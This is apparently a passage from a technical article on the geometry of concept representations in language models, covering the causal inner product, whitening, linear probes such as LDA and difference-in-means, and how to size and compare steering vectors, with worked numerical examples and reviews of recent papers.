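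The vector (4, −4) is also the steering vector for gender. Adding it raises the logit of "queen" relative to "king" and of "reine" relative to "roi" by 4, and leaves the difference between "roi" and "king" unchanged. If each word starts at 25%, "queen" and "reine" end up at 49% each, and the two French words still total 50%. Adding the gender direction, (4, 0), raises "queen" relative to "king" by the same amount, but it also raises "roi" relative to "king" by 4. As a result, "reine" ends up at 96%, and the two French words total 98%.

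This example shows the freedom in D. Any matrix [[a, −a], [−a, a + b]] with positive a and b makes gender and language orthogonal, and the inverse covariance is the case a = b = 4. The steering vector for gender always points along (1, −1), but the cosine between the gender direction and the difference between "king" and "reine" changes from 0.71 when a = b to 0.32 when a = 1 and b = 9. The choice of D therefore affects the cosines between related concepts but leaves those between separable concepts at zero.

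The example works because each combination of gender and language occurs once. If the vocabulary contained a second masculine French word in the same place as "roi", the cosine between gender and language under the new inverse covariance would be 0.17. Steering towards female would then also push towards French, by a sixth as much, even though the two concepts would be as separable as before.

Park and colleagues checked their assumption on LLaMA-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The scores for gender and English-versus-French were uncorrelated, while those for two verb-form concepts were correlated. But when M is the inverse covariance, the correlation between two concepts' scores equals their cosine under M, so the check gives the same information as measuring the cosine directly.

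### Experiments on LLaMA-2 and Gemma

The main experiments used LLaMA-2-7B and 27 concepts, most of them from a standard set of word analogies. The concepts included verb forms, plurals, countries and their capitals, capitalisation, gender, four pairs of languages, and common versus rare words. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs, and its direction was the average difference over the pairs. Each word had to be a single token, because LLaMA-2 has no unembedding vector for a word it splits, such as "princess" ("prin" and "cess"). Some tokens add noise because they also appear in unrelated words, as the French word "est" does in "estuary".

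For nearly every concept, the word pairs lined up with the direction computed from the other pairs much better than random word pairs did. The clearest exception was the relation between a thing and its parts, as in "bus" and "seats".

Park and colleagues then drew a heatmap of the causal inner products between all 27 concepts. Most were near zero. The larger values formed blocks of related concepts, such as the ten about verbs and the four language pairs. Capitalisation also had larger inner products with every language pair except French–Spanish, which makes sense because German capitalises all nouns, while French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules.

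In a probing test, the French–Spanish direction separated contexts from French and Spanish Wikipedia, and the gender direction did not. This result supports the idea that concepts have linear representations, but it doesn't help us choose M, because scoring an activation doesn't require an inner product.

For the intervention test, they generated contexts with ChatGPT-4, kept 15 in which LLaMA-2's top prediction was "king", and added increasing multiples of the steering vector for gender. After "Long live the", the top prediction changed from "king" to "Queen" and then "queen", and "king" eventually fell out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top prediction eventually became "woman", with "queen" second. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" rose, while those of "King" over "king" stayed roughly constant.

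The last result is less informative than it may look. Adding v changes the log-odds between two tokens by vᵀ(g₁ − g₂) in every context, so the 15 contexts are not 15 separate tests. Whether the off-target log-odds change depends on the same inner products shown in the heatmap. The paper also doesn't report the same intervention with the Euclidean product.

The paper compares heatmaps of the Euclidean and causal inner products between concepts. On LLaMA-2, most separable concepts were also nearly orthogonal under the Euclidean product, which the paper describes as surprising. It suggests that initialisation or some regularising effect of training may favour unembedding vectors that spread about equally in all directions. The causal product still did better for some concepts. For example, it corrected the large Euclidean inner products between common-versus-rare and many unrelated concepts,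 and the small ones between English–French and the other language pairs, even those that also involve French.

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) offer a theory of why the Euclidean product might work. They model each token as a list of binary concepts, some of which the context already determines. Learning to predict the next token then partly involves classifying contexts by whether a concept is on or off. Gradient descent on this problem tends towards the separating direction with the widest margin, so the word differences for a concept become parallel. They argue that the same tendency can make independent concepts almost orthogonal under the dot product. Their proof that the differences become parallel holds the context vectors fixed and assumes plain gradient descent, whereas most language models are trained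 with Adam.

The theory also doesn't explain why the Euclidean heatmap showed no sensible pattern in Gemma-2B when the causal one still did. Park and colleagues suggest that this may be because Gemma uses the same vectors for its input embeddings and its unembeddings, which could make their origin meaningful. But shifting the origin doesn't change the differences between word vectors, so the origin alone can't explain the result. Sharing the vectors also removes most of the freedom to change coordinates that motivated the causal inner product, so the Euclidean product failed in the model whose architecture gives more reason to use it.

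### Categories and hierarchies

Many concepts, such as "animal", have no counterfactual pairs. No word differs from "dog" only in not referring to an animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to such categories, using whitened coordinates, where the causal inner product becomes the ordinary dot product.

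They also require that a steering vector for "animal" not change the relative probabilities of different animals, because a vector that raised "dog" more than "cat" would partly steer towards dogs. If a vector meets this condition exactly, every animal word has the same dot product with it. With a suitable choice of origin, every other word has a dot product of zero. This gives the vector a natural length as well as a direction, so it makes sense to add and subtract the vectors for different categories.

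The vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "animal" represents being a mammal rather than some other animal. Pushing the model towards "animal" must not affect that distinction, so the difference has to be orthogonal to the "animal" vector. If the model can set the probabilities of several categories freely, their vectors form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four.

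Park and colleagues (2024) tested these predictions on Gemma-2B with WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They used 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories, and estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words, using a regularised covariance matrix. The remaining 30% had about the predicted projection onto the vector, and random words had projections near zero. When they shuffled which unembedding vector belonged to which word, the held-out words also had projections near zero. This is good evidence that words in the same category share a component.

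They also pushed activations from "plant" towards "animal". The log-odds of animal words over plant words rose by 5.13 on average, while the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by only −0.06. However, that change had a standard deviation of 1.22, which corresponds to a factor of 3.4 in the odds, so the push still affected individual word pairs.

The cosine between the parent's vector and the difference between child and parent was close to zero for most categories, as predicted. It was not close to zero when the vectors were centred but not whitened. The experiment also included two controls.

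In one control, they replaced the true parent with a random category, and the cosine moved far from zero. They take this as a sign that the orthogonality isn't just a by-product of high dimension. But the cosine in this control would be far from zero even if all the vectors were random, because subtracting any vector b from an unrelated vector a of the same length gives a vector whose cosine with b is about −0.71.

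The shuffled vectors are a better control. When Park and colleagues (2024) used all the words in each category, the shuffled vectors also gave cosines near zero, because the child's words are a subset of the parent's. Suppose the parent has N words with mutually orthogonal vectors of squared length s, and let p and c be the average vectors of the parent and child. Then pᵀp = cᵀp = s/N, so (c − p)ᵀp = 0, whatever the words mean.

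To break this link, they estimated each category from a separate random 70% of its words. The real vectors still gave cosines near zero, while the shuffled ones moved to around −0.2. The same arithmetic predicts about −0.24 for random vectors when the child has half of the parent's words. The real vectors probably stay near zero because words in a category share a component, so two samples of the words have similar averages. That confirms the held-out test. It is weaker evidence that hierarchies have a special geometry, because what a child adds to its parent only has to be orthogonal to the parent, and unrelated directions in 2,048 dimensions are nearly always orthogonal.

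The pattern may also come from simple word statistics. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. For example, "tree" occurs near "plant" more often than near "organism". They modelled co-occurrence as decaying exponentially with distance in the hierarchy and computed word vectors from that model alone. The cosine between the parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors was again near zero. They conclude that the pattern doesn't need a mechanism specific to hierarchies.

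Nava and Wyart also predicted that the main directions of variation should separate broad branches first, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors matched this prediction much better than shuffled ones. The conclusions were similar with and without whitening, so the tree structure doesn't seem to depend on the causal inner product.

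### How much orthogonality comes from whitening

Critics of both papers argue that whitening in a high-dimensional space makes almost everything look orthogonal. They first argued this in the LessWrong post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. Using the published code on Gemma-2B, they replaced the animals with emotions and found that joy and sadness were nearly orthogonal, though one might expect opposites to have a negative cosine. They then tried nonsense categories of unrelated objects, and finally replaced the trained unembedding vectors with random ones. They got the same orthogonality and simplices each time.

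Near-orthogonality is expected in high dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.02 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. Simplices are also unsurprising, since any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron.

Whitening adds to the effect in a way that we can calculate. Take all pairs of centred unembedding vectors and average their squared cosines, giving more weight to longer vectors (in proportion to the product of the two squared lengths). If C is the covariance matrix and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, this average equals

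tr(C²) / (tr C)².

The average overlap can't be smaller than 1/d, and it equals 1/d exactly when C is a multiple of the identity. Whitening makes C the identity, so it reduces the average overlap to this minimum in any model, trained or not. Evidence that the new inner product reflects meaning therefore has to come from which pairs still overlap, not from a general drop in overlap.

The emotions are the least convincing of the critics' examples. Joy and sadness are both kinds of emotion, so under the theory they should relate to "emotion" as birds and fish relate to "animal". The nonsense categories are a better test, although a commenter on the LessWrong post worried that words picked by ChatGPT might not be random enough. The random unembedding vectors avoid both problems and show that near-orthogonality and simplices alone are not evidence of what a model has learned.

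The blocks in the LLaMA-2 heatmap are harder to dismiss, but they may partly result from word pairs that share words. The concepts "accept" to "accepts" and "accept" to "accepted" both subtract the vector for "accept". If the three vectors were random and equally long, the two differences would still have a cosine of 0.5. Lists of such pairs will therefore produce some blocks in any model, and Park and colleagues (2023) didn't run the heatmap on shuffled vectors to measure this effect. The overlap between capitalisation and the language pairs is better evidence, because pairs such as "always" and "Always" share no words with pairs such as "ami" and "Freund", and the overlap follows the actual spelling rules.

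The critics also say that the definition of a causal inner product would allow one that makes all distinct vectors orthogonal, but no such inner product exists. For any non-zero u, the vectors u and 2u are distinct, and their inner product is 2uᵀMu, which is positive. In d dimensions, at most d non-zero vectors can be mutually orthogonal.

For any set of up to d linearly independent directions in a d-dimensional space, some inner product makes them all orthogonal, whatever they mean. Finding one for 27 concepts in 4,096 dimensions therefore shows little. The definition of a causal inner product also requires separable concepts to be orthogonal but doesn't require related concepts to overlap. The LLaMA-2 result is still somewhat informative because Park and colleagues computed M from the whole vocabulary instead of fitting it to the 27 concepts, and because some related concepts did overlap.

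### Uses in 2026

In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) apply the causal inner product to all 28 pairs of eight European languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They acknowledge the critics' point that whitening in high dimensions can produce near-orthogonality, so they look at which pairs deviate from it.

The directions for two language pairs were usually nearly orthogonal if the pairs had no language in common. Directions for pairs that shared a language overlapped more, but they would do so even if all eight languages were equally far apart, in which case two directions starting from the same language would have a cosine of 0.5. A more interesting overlap is that the direction from Italian to Portuguese partly separated French contexts from Spanish ones, probably because the languages are related.

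Marinov and colleagues see a practical risk in this, because developers often build filters and steering methods in one language, which could have side effects in others. When the researchers added the language directions to activations, the log-odds shifted as expected for many concepts, but the effect on generated text was limited.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the causal inner product. It puts activations and unembedding vectors into a shared space and studies how concepts combine there.

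### Limits of the method

The estimate of M works only at the final layer because it needs the unembedding vectors. Park and colleagues (2024) consider it an open question how to interpret the geometry of the inner layers, where most steering takes place.

The method also needs concepts that single tokens can express, which rules out "Babe Ruth" as an example of a baseball player. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) avoids this restriction by using a linear map from the child concept's activation at an earlier layer to the parent concept's activation at a later one. For concepts such as truthfulness or sycophancy, it isn't clear what the word pairs would be.

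The method is also limited in what it keeps constant. The theorem covers only the log-odds between chosen pairs of words, and Park and colleagues (2026) point out that "logit differences are not probabilities". The softmax total includes every token, so a change in the logit of a token outside the pairs can change every token's probability.

Suppose the four-word example is part of a large vocabulary that also contains the token "a" at (2, 0), with M unchanged. If these five tokens start at 20% each and the rest have negligible probability, adding (4, −4) raises the logit of "a" by 8. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" still rise by 4, and those of "roi" over "king" don't change. But the probability of "a" rises from 20% to 96%, while that of "queen" falls from 20% to 2%. Their later method, dual steering, therefore measures off-target change in the probabilities themselves.

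## Linear probes and the covariance they use

Unlike the causal inner product, linear probes can be used at any layer and for concepts that no single word expresses. Researchers record activations h at some layer for examples with and without a concept, such as true and false statements, and look for a readout vector w whose score wᵀh separates the two groups. Safety researchers use these probes to check whether a model is lying or making something up. The relevant covariance here is that of the activations, and only some of the common methods for choosing w use it.

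### Three ways to choose the direction

Let Δ be the difference in means, the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. Let Σ_W be the within-class covariance, which measures how activations vary among examples with the same label.

The simplest probe sets its weights w equal to Δ, the difference between two average activations. Because Δ is a displacement between activations, it is a vector to add to an activation. Using its entries as weights converts it into a readout vector through the inner product with M = I.

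Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, sets w = Σ_W⁻¹Δ. This is the same conversion with M = Σ_W⁻¹, and it is equivalent to whitening the activations with Σ_W and using the difference between the whitened class means as the probe. Of all linear probes, this one has the largest gap between the two classes' average scores relative to the spread of scores within each class. If both classes follow normal distributions with covariance Σ_W, no classifier, linear or nonlinear, is more accurate. Replacing Σ_W with the covariance of all the activations gives the same direction, because the two differ only by a multiple of ΔΔᵀ.

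Logistic regression estimates the probability that an activation h contains the concept as 1/(1 + e^−(wᵀh + b)). It chooses the weights w and the offset b that make the training labels most probable, which requires no inner product between activations. If the classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the direction of w approaches the LDA direction as the amount of training data grows.

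Suppose that Δ = (1, 1) and that Σ_W has 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The concept shifts both coordinates equally, but the first is much noisier. If the classes are normal and equally common, and the threshold is halfway between their average scores, a probe's accuracy is

Φ(wᵀΔ / 2√(wᵀΣ_W w)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

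| Probe | Weights | Gap between average scores | Standard deviation of scores within a class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (1, 1) | 2 | 2.06 | 69% |
| Second coordinate only | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 84% |
| LDA | (0.25, 4) | 4.25 | 2.06 | 85% |

The difference in means does badly because it gives the noisy coordinate as much weight as the clean one. Ignoring the noisy coordinate recovers nearly all of the lost performance.

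The directions Δ and Σ_W⁻¹Δ coincide when the within-class variance is the same in every direction. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) adds that they stay close as long as the condition number κ of the covariance, the ratio of its largest variance to its smallest, is bounded. By a standard inequality, the Euclidean cosine between them is at least 2√κ/(1 + κ), which is 0.8 for κ = 4 and about 0.2 for κ = 100. In the example, κ is 16, the bound is 0.47 and the actual cosine is 0.75.

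### How a penalty brings back the Euclidean product

If an invertible matrix A changes the activations from h to Ah, a probe with weights w keeps the same scores when its weights become A⁻ᵀw. Unpenalised logistic regression therefore finds an equivalent probe in any coordinates. But researchers usually add an ℓ2 penalty, λwᵀw, to stop the weights from fitting noise. This penalty is proportional to the squared Euclidean length of w, which generally changes when w becomes A⁻ᵀw. Yao and colleagues point out that the penalised fit is only guaranteed to stay equivalent under rotations and reflections.

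The penalty also pulls the probe towards the difference in means, Δ. When λ is very large, the weights stay close to zero and point along Δ, the direction in which the fit improves fastest from zero.

In the example, dividing the first coordinate of every activation by 4 changes the unpenalised probe from (0.25, 4) to (1, 4), but its scores and its 85% accuracy stay the same. A heavily penalised probe points along Δ, which is (1, 1) in the old coordinates and (0.25, 1) in the new ones. The rescaling raises this probe's accuracy from 69% to 85%, because both coordinates now have the same within-class variance. With this much penalty, the choice of units affects accuracy as much as the choice between the difference in means and LDA.

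Even in the residual stream, the overall scale is arbitrary, and it changes the effect of a given penalty λ. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured an average within-class variance per coordinate of about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. A λ that dominates the fit for the Llama model can be negligible for the Gemma model.

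Dropping the penalty doesn't always remove the probe's dependence on an inner product. When activations have more dimensions than there are examples, many probes can separate the training data perfectly. As the penalty shrinks to zero, logistic regression tends towards the probe with the widest margin, measured in Euclidean distance.

### Filters and patterns

A good probe can be a poor steering vector, for a reason already known from brain research. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish filters, which are the weights that extract a signal from measurements, from patterns, which describe how the signal appears in them.

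In the simplest example from Haufe and colleagues, one channel records a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and a second channel records only the heartbeat. The filter (1, −1) subtracts the second channel from the first and recovers the brain signal. Reading these weights as a map of the brain would suggest that the signal is equally strong in both channels, even though the second contains none of it. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place.

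They prove that the pattern for a filter w is proportional to Σw, where Σ is the covariance of the measurements. Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one channel and the filter's output. In the heartbeat example, this gives the correct pattern, (1, 0).

For LDA, the pattern is the difference in means:

Σ_W w = Σ_W Σ_W⁻¹Δ = Δ.

Multiplying the LDA weights w by the within-class covariance Σ_W gives the difference between the two class means. Using the full covariance instead of Σ_W only changes the length of the resulting vector. This multiplication is the conversion M⁻¹w with M equal to the inverse covariance, whereas adding the LDA weights directly to an activation uses M = I.

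In the two-dimensional example, the average activation with the concept differs from the average without it by (1, 1). Adding this difference to an activation raises its LDA score by 4.25. Adding (0.07, 1.06), which points along the LDA weights, raises the score by the same amount but hardly changes the first coordinate. If later layers respond to the concept through the first coordinate, this second change will have little effect on them, even though it raises the score by the full gap between the two averages.

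This doesn't prove that Δ is the best vector to add. A pattern describes how activations vary with the concept in a dataset, and later layers may respond to only some of that variation, so experiments are needed to find out whether Δ is the best choice.

Sadeghi and Becker tested directions of the form (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δ, ranging from a strongly whitened probe at small λ to the difference in means at large λ. They used three instruction-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. To compare steering fairly, they scaled each push to change the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same average amount.

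Detection was measured by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance. Detection was best when λ was close to the average within-class variance, with an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference in means, Δ. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to Δ than the best direction for detection was. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers 21–64% as much as Δ did, but for sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δ.

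### Results on language models

Marks and Tegmark introduced the difference in means as a probe for truth in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), calling it mass-mean probing. They defined one version that scores an activation h by Δᵀh, and another, for test data from the same distribution as the training data, that scores it by ΔᵀΣ_W⁻¹h, which is LDA. Later papers that cite them for "difference in means" usually refer to the first version.

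The plain difference in means did well in *AXBENCH*, a large benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025). They trained detectors on 144 examples per concept, for 500 concepts at each of four sites in two Gemma models. The difference in means had an average AUROC of 0.942, not significantly different from the logistic probe's 0.940. Features from sparse autoencoders, which need no labels, reached 0.695. The difference in means was better than the probe as a steering vector, scoring 0.239 out of 2 compared with 0.098.

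The tie in detection is weak evidence about the right inner product. A classifier that only counted words, without using the model's activations, scored 0.914, so most of the concepts could be detected from vocabulary alone. The benchmark also didn't include LDA, and 144 examples would have been too few to estimate the full covariance well in the smaller model's 2,304 dimensions.

Whitening did much better in tests on hallucinations by Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. They compared probes that separate factual from hallucinated text in three models and three datasets, with these average AUROCs:

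| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.834 |
| LDA with shrinkage (a covariance estimate pulled towards a simpler matrix) | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression with an ℓ2 penalty | 0.952 |
| The same logistic regression after whitening | 0.790 |

LDA closed 73% of the gap between the difference in means and the best probe, so the covariance contains useful information. But the best probe became the worst of the four when fitted to whitened activations. One explanation is that the ordinary penalty on large weights discourages a probe from using low-variance directions, because it needs large weights to get much of a score from them. After whitening, the penalty applies equally to all directions, including thousands that contain mostly noise.

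The paper's title comes from another result. Removing the component along Δ from the activations reduced detection to 0.499, which the paper presents as evidence that the signal is mostly a shift in the mean. But removing that component makes the two class averages equal, so every linear probe has the same average score for both classes. Linear detection would have fallen to about chance whatever the shape of the signal. The experiment doesn't show that projecting onto Δ is a good way to read the signal, and the 0.834 suggests it isn't.

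These tests drew training and test examples from the same dataset. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained probes on trivia questions from TriviaQA and tested them on two other question sets, HaluEval and PopQA. They added the word "True" or "False" after a model's own answer and trained the probe to detect whether the added word was right. This stops the probe from using clues such as the length of the answer. Each table cell gives the AUROC of the difference in means, followed by that of LDA.

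| Model | TriviaQA (validation) | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.66 / 0.77 | 0.62 / 0.70 | not significant / 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.55 / 0.66 | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.59 / 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.54 / 0.70 | 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.67 / 0.60 |

LDA was better in all three models on the original dataset and in four of the six transfers, but it was worse in both transfers on Qwen. Noise in the covariance estimate can't easily explain the Qwen results, because Bhandari and colleagues had at least 280 training examples per dimension and shrinkage barely changed the results.

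The Qwen result is also hard to count as a success for the difference in means, because that method was close to chance on the data it came from. On PopQA, models asked for clarification much more often, and the automatic grading counted those replies as wrong. A non-linear probe beat both methods in five of the six transfers, possibly because the label depends on the answer and the added word together, so a linear probe can detect it only if the model has already compared the two.

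For probes meant to catch deception, the choice of training data can matter more than the covariance. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried the difference in means, LDA and logistic regression on Llama-3.3-70B, and chose a lightly penalised logistic probe for its performance across domains. Probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, such as definitions, empirical facts or events in fiction, transferred well to the other four. Nearly all of them failed, with AUROCs around 0.55, on sycophantic lying, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each of them, which shows that a suitable direction existed even though training on one kind of truth didn't produce it.

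### When whitening helps and when it hurts

Whitening helps most when activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept and this variation overlaps with Δ. In language models, the unrelated variation can be much larger than the signal. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that in a Gemma model, the LDA direction for sycophancy accounted for 0.1% of the variance of the activations. After that direction was removed, a single other direction accounted for 46.6%. If Δ has even a small component along such a high-variance direction, the noise it adds to the score can be larger than the signal. LDA gives the direction a small weight, or a negative one if that cancels noise from other directions.

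Inverting the estimated covariance makes a probe worse when there are too few examples. The estimate then has no variance in many directions and too little in others, so the inverse gives large weights to directions whose variance in the sample was low only by chance. Shrinkage reduces the problem but doesn't always solve it.

*Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) compares LDA with shrinkage to a classifier that picks the nearest class average, using text embeddings and a few labelled examples per class. LDA won in all 16 settings with embeddings from E5-Mistral, by 7.1 percentage points on average, but lost in all 16 with embeddings from BGE-large. The number of examples is therefore not enough to predict whether whitening will help. The paper suggests that Euclidean distance suits E5-Mistral's embeddings poorly, but it didn't measure their geometry.

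Using the covariance can also hurt when the covariance changes between training and use. Suppose the two variances in the two-dimensional example swap after training, so that the second coordinate becomes the noisy one, while the class averages stay the same. The accuracy of the LDA probe falls from 85% to 60%. The difference-in-means probe stays at 69%, because it never relied on the first coordinate being the noisy one. For a deception probe that has to work in situations its designers didn't foresee, this is a reason to test both methods.

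### The cosine between two probes

Researchers often compare probes for two concepts by their Euclidean cosine. This can be completely different from the correlation between the probes' scores, which is their cosine with M = Σ. If the activations have variances of 4 and 0.25 and no correlation between coordinates, the results for two pairs of probes are:

| Probes | Euclidean cosine | Correlation of scores |
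|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0.88 |
| (1, 4) and (−1, 4) | 0.88 | 0 |

The first pair looks unrelated but gives nearly the same ranking of examples. In the second pair, which looks similar, one score does not help predict the other.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found the first kind of mismatch in real models. Euclidean cosines between truthfulness probes were near zero for most pairs of domains, including definitions and empirical facts, even though the definitions probe reached an AUROC of 0.99 on the empirical-facts data. They attribute the mismatch to thousands of directions in which the activations barely vary. These directions add noise to the Euclidean cosine but have almost no effect on the probes' scores.

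In one experiment, weighting the cosine similarity between probes by the covariance of the test data let a linear fit explain 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the Euclidean cosine. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) repeated the comparison across more models, layers and types of task. The covariance-weighted cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in every case, and the Euclidean cosine as little as 6%.

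Much of this agreement follows from algebra, as they show. The reference probe r is trained on the new domain and is close to Σ⁻¹Δ for that domain. Then wᵀΣr = wᵀΔ, so the weighted cosine is proportional to the gap between w's average scores on the two classes, divided by the spread of its scores. AUROC depends on almost the same ratio. The result confirms that Σ is the right matrix for comparing what two probes detect, but it has limited use for predicting AUROC, because training r requires labelled data from the new domain, and anyone with that data could measure the AUROC directly. The match was also looser, at 79%, when the reference probe was a difference in means.

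A high correlation between two probes' scores doesn't show that the model connects the two concepts, because the correlation may come from the dataset and disappear on a more balanced one. Claims based on the cosine of two probes therefore need to include both the metric and the dataset used.

Probe results also depend on how the probes are fitted. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues report that the probe for sycophantic lying is less aligned with other truthfulness probes in chat models than in their base models. This difference appeared with a light penalty in Llama models, but only with a penalty 10,000 times stronger in two Qwen models.

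## Steering vectors and the size of a push

Steering changes a model's activations rather than scoring them as probing does. In the most common method, contrastive activation addition, researchers compute the difference in means Δ at some layer and replace each activation h with h + αΔ while the model generates its answer. The coefficient α sets the strength.

This recipe needs only averages, subtraction and multiplication by a number, so the same α produces the same text in any coordinates. Researchers need an inner product when they measure a push's size, compare the push with another, or derive it from a probe.

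### Lengths and probe weights

Many implementations divide the steering vector by its Euclidean length. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) then multiply the result by a fraction of the length of the activation they are steering. In the residual stream of an RMSNorm transformer, this fraction is the same in every equivalent version of the model, so the size of the push is at least well defined.

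Normalising also discards information. The steering vector Δ in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) is the average difference between paired texts that share a prompt but end in opposite answers. If each pair's difference has length 1 and any two differences have a cosine of 0.25, the average over many pairs has a length of about 0.5. A short Δ can therefore indicate that the differences point in different directions, and dividing Δ by its length removes this evidence.

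Researchers also rescale steering vectors to equal length to make comparisons fair. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) rescales a vector built from several principal directions to the length of the difference in means before comparing the two. But pushes of equal Euclidean length can disturb the model by very different amounts, as the pruning experiments on Llama 3.2 3B showed. Sadeghi and Becker avoided this problem by comparing pushes that changed predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

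Adding a probe's weights to an activation relies directly on the Euclidean inner product. One method in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses a linear classifier's weights as the steering vector because they are perpendicular, under the dot product, to the boundary between the classes. Another method learns a metric M for comparing activations, but then steers along M's leading eigenvector. A metric's eigenvectors depend on the choice of coordinates, so this step still relies on the Euclidean inner product.

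### The least-cost push

Suppose we want to raise a score qᵀh by an amount ρ, where q is a readout vector such as a probe. Many pushes δ satisfy qᵀδ = ρ. If the cost of a push is δᵀMδ, the cheapest one is

δ* = ρM⁻¹q / (qᵀM⁻¹q),

and it costs ρ²/(qᵀM⁻¹q). To see why, write any other push that raises the score by ρ as δ* + e, where qᵀe = 0. Its cost is

δ*ᵀMδ* + 2eᵀMδ* + eᵀMe.

Since Mδ* is a multiple of q, the middle term is zero. The last term is positive unless e is zero, so every other push is larger, as measured by M.

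With M = I, the formula becomes ρq/(qᵀq), which is ordinary steering along the probe. With M equal to the covariance of the unembedding vectors, it gives the causal steering direction. The formula gives the same intervention in any coordinates, provided M is transformed along with them.

For example, let q = (1, 1) and ρ = 1, and let M be the diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1. Under M, a step along the first coordinate then has 100 times the squared length of a step of the same Euclidean length along the second.

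| Push | δ | Euclidean length | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the probe (M = I) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 25.25 |
| Least-cost | (0.0099, 0.9901) | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The Euclidean push is shorter than the least-cost push but has 25.5 times its cost. Comparing the two at equal length would hide this difference. If we shrink the least-cost push to the Euclidean push's length of 0.71, it raises the score by 0.71 instead of 1. It then looks like the weaker method, although it has only 2% of the Euclidean push's cost.

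*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which takes M from the model's output, bounds how much larger the wrong metric can make a push, and the bound also applies here. If the squared length of a unit step under M is κ times as large in the direction where it is greatest as in the direction where it is smallest, the squared length of the Euclidean push under M is at most (1 + κ)²/(4κ) times the minimum. This bound is 25.5 for κ = 100, so the example is a worst case, but it is only 1.125 for κ = 2.

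If q lies along one of M's axes, both methods give the same push, however uneven M is. In the example, q = (1, 0) gives the push (1, 0) either way. The Euclidean push is larger than necessary, as measured by M, only when the probe mixes directions that M weights differently.

Wang and colleagues also point out that any direction that changes the concept is the smallest such push for some choice of M and q. Showing that a steering method is optimal under some metric M therefore supports the method only if M measures something worth keeping small.

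### Staying close to the data

One candidate for M is the inverse covariance of the activations, Σ⁻¹, which measures the size of a push by its squared Mahalanobis length. The motivation is that later layers learned to process activations like those in the data and may behave unpredictably on others.

The example fits this reading if the two activation coordinates are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. The Euclidean push then moves the activation by 5 standard deviations along the first coordinate. The push that minimizes Mahalanobis length has a length of just under 1.

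With M = Σ⁻¹, the formula gives a push along Σq, the pattern that Haufe and colleagues recommended for interpreting brain recordings. The tutorial *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016) likewise multiplies classifier weights by the data covariance, and warns that the resulting patterns are unreliable when the classifier performs badly.

If q is the LDA probe, Σq points along Δ, the difference in means. Of all the pushes that raise the LDA score by a given amount, the one along Δ therefore has the smallest Mahalanobis norm, even though Δ is computed without the covariance. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) also obtains Δ, by regressing each coordinate of the activations on the concept label, and notes that rescaling the coordinates distorts a classifier's weights but not this result.

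The difference in means is also more stable than the probe's weights. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes trained five times on different subsets of the questions. The cosine between the two least similar versions of the weights had a median of 0.82 in a Llama model and 0.84 in a Qwen model. The median was 0.99 for both the pattern and the difference in means. Some of the variation in the weights may lie in directions that hardly affect the probe's scores, but adding the weights to an activation adds all of that variation.

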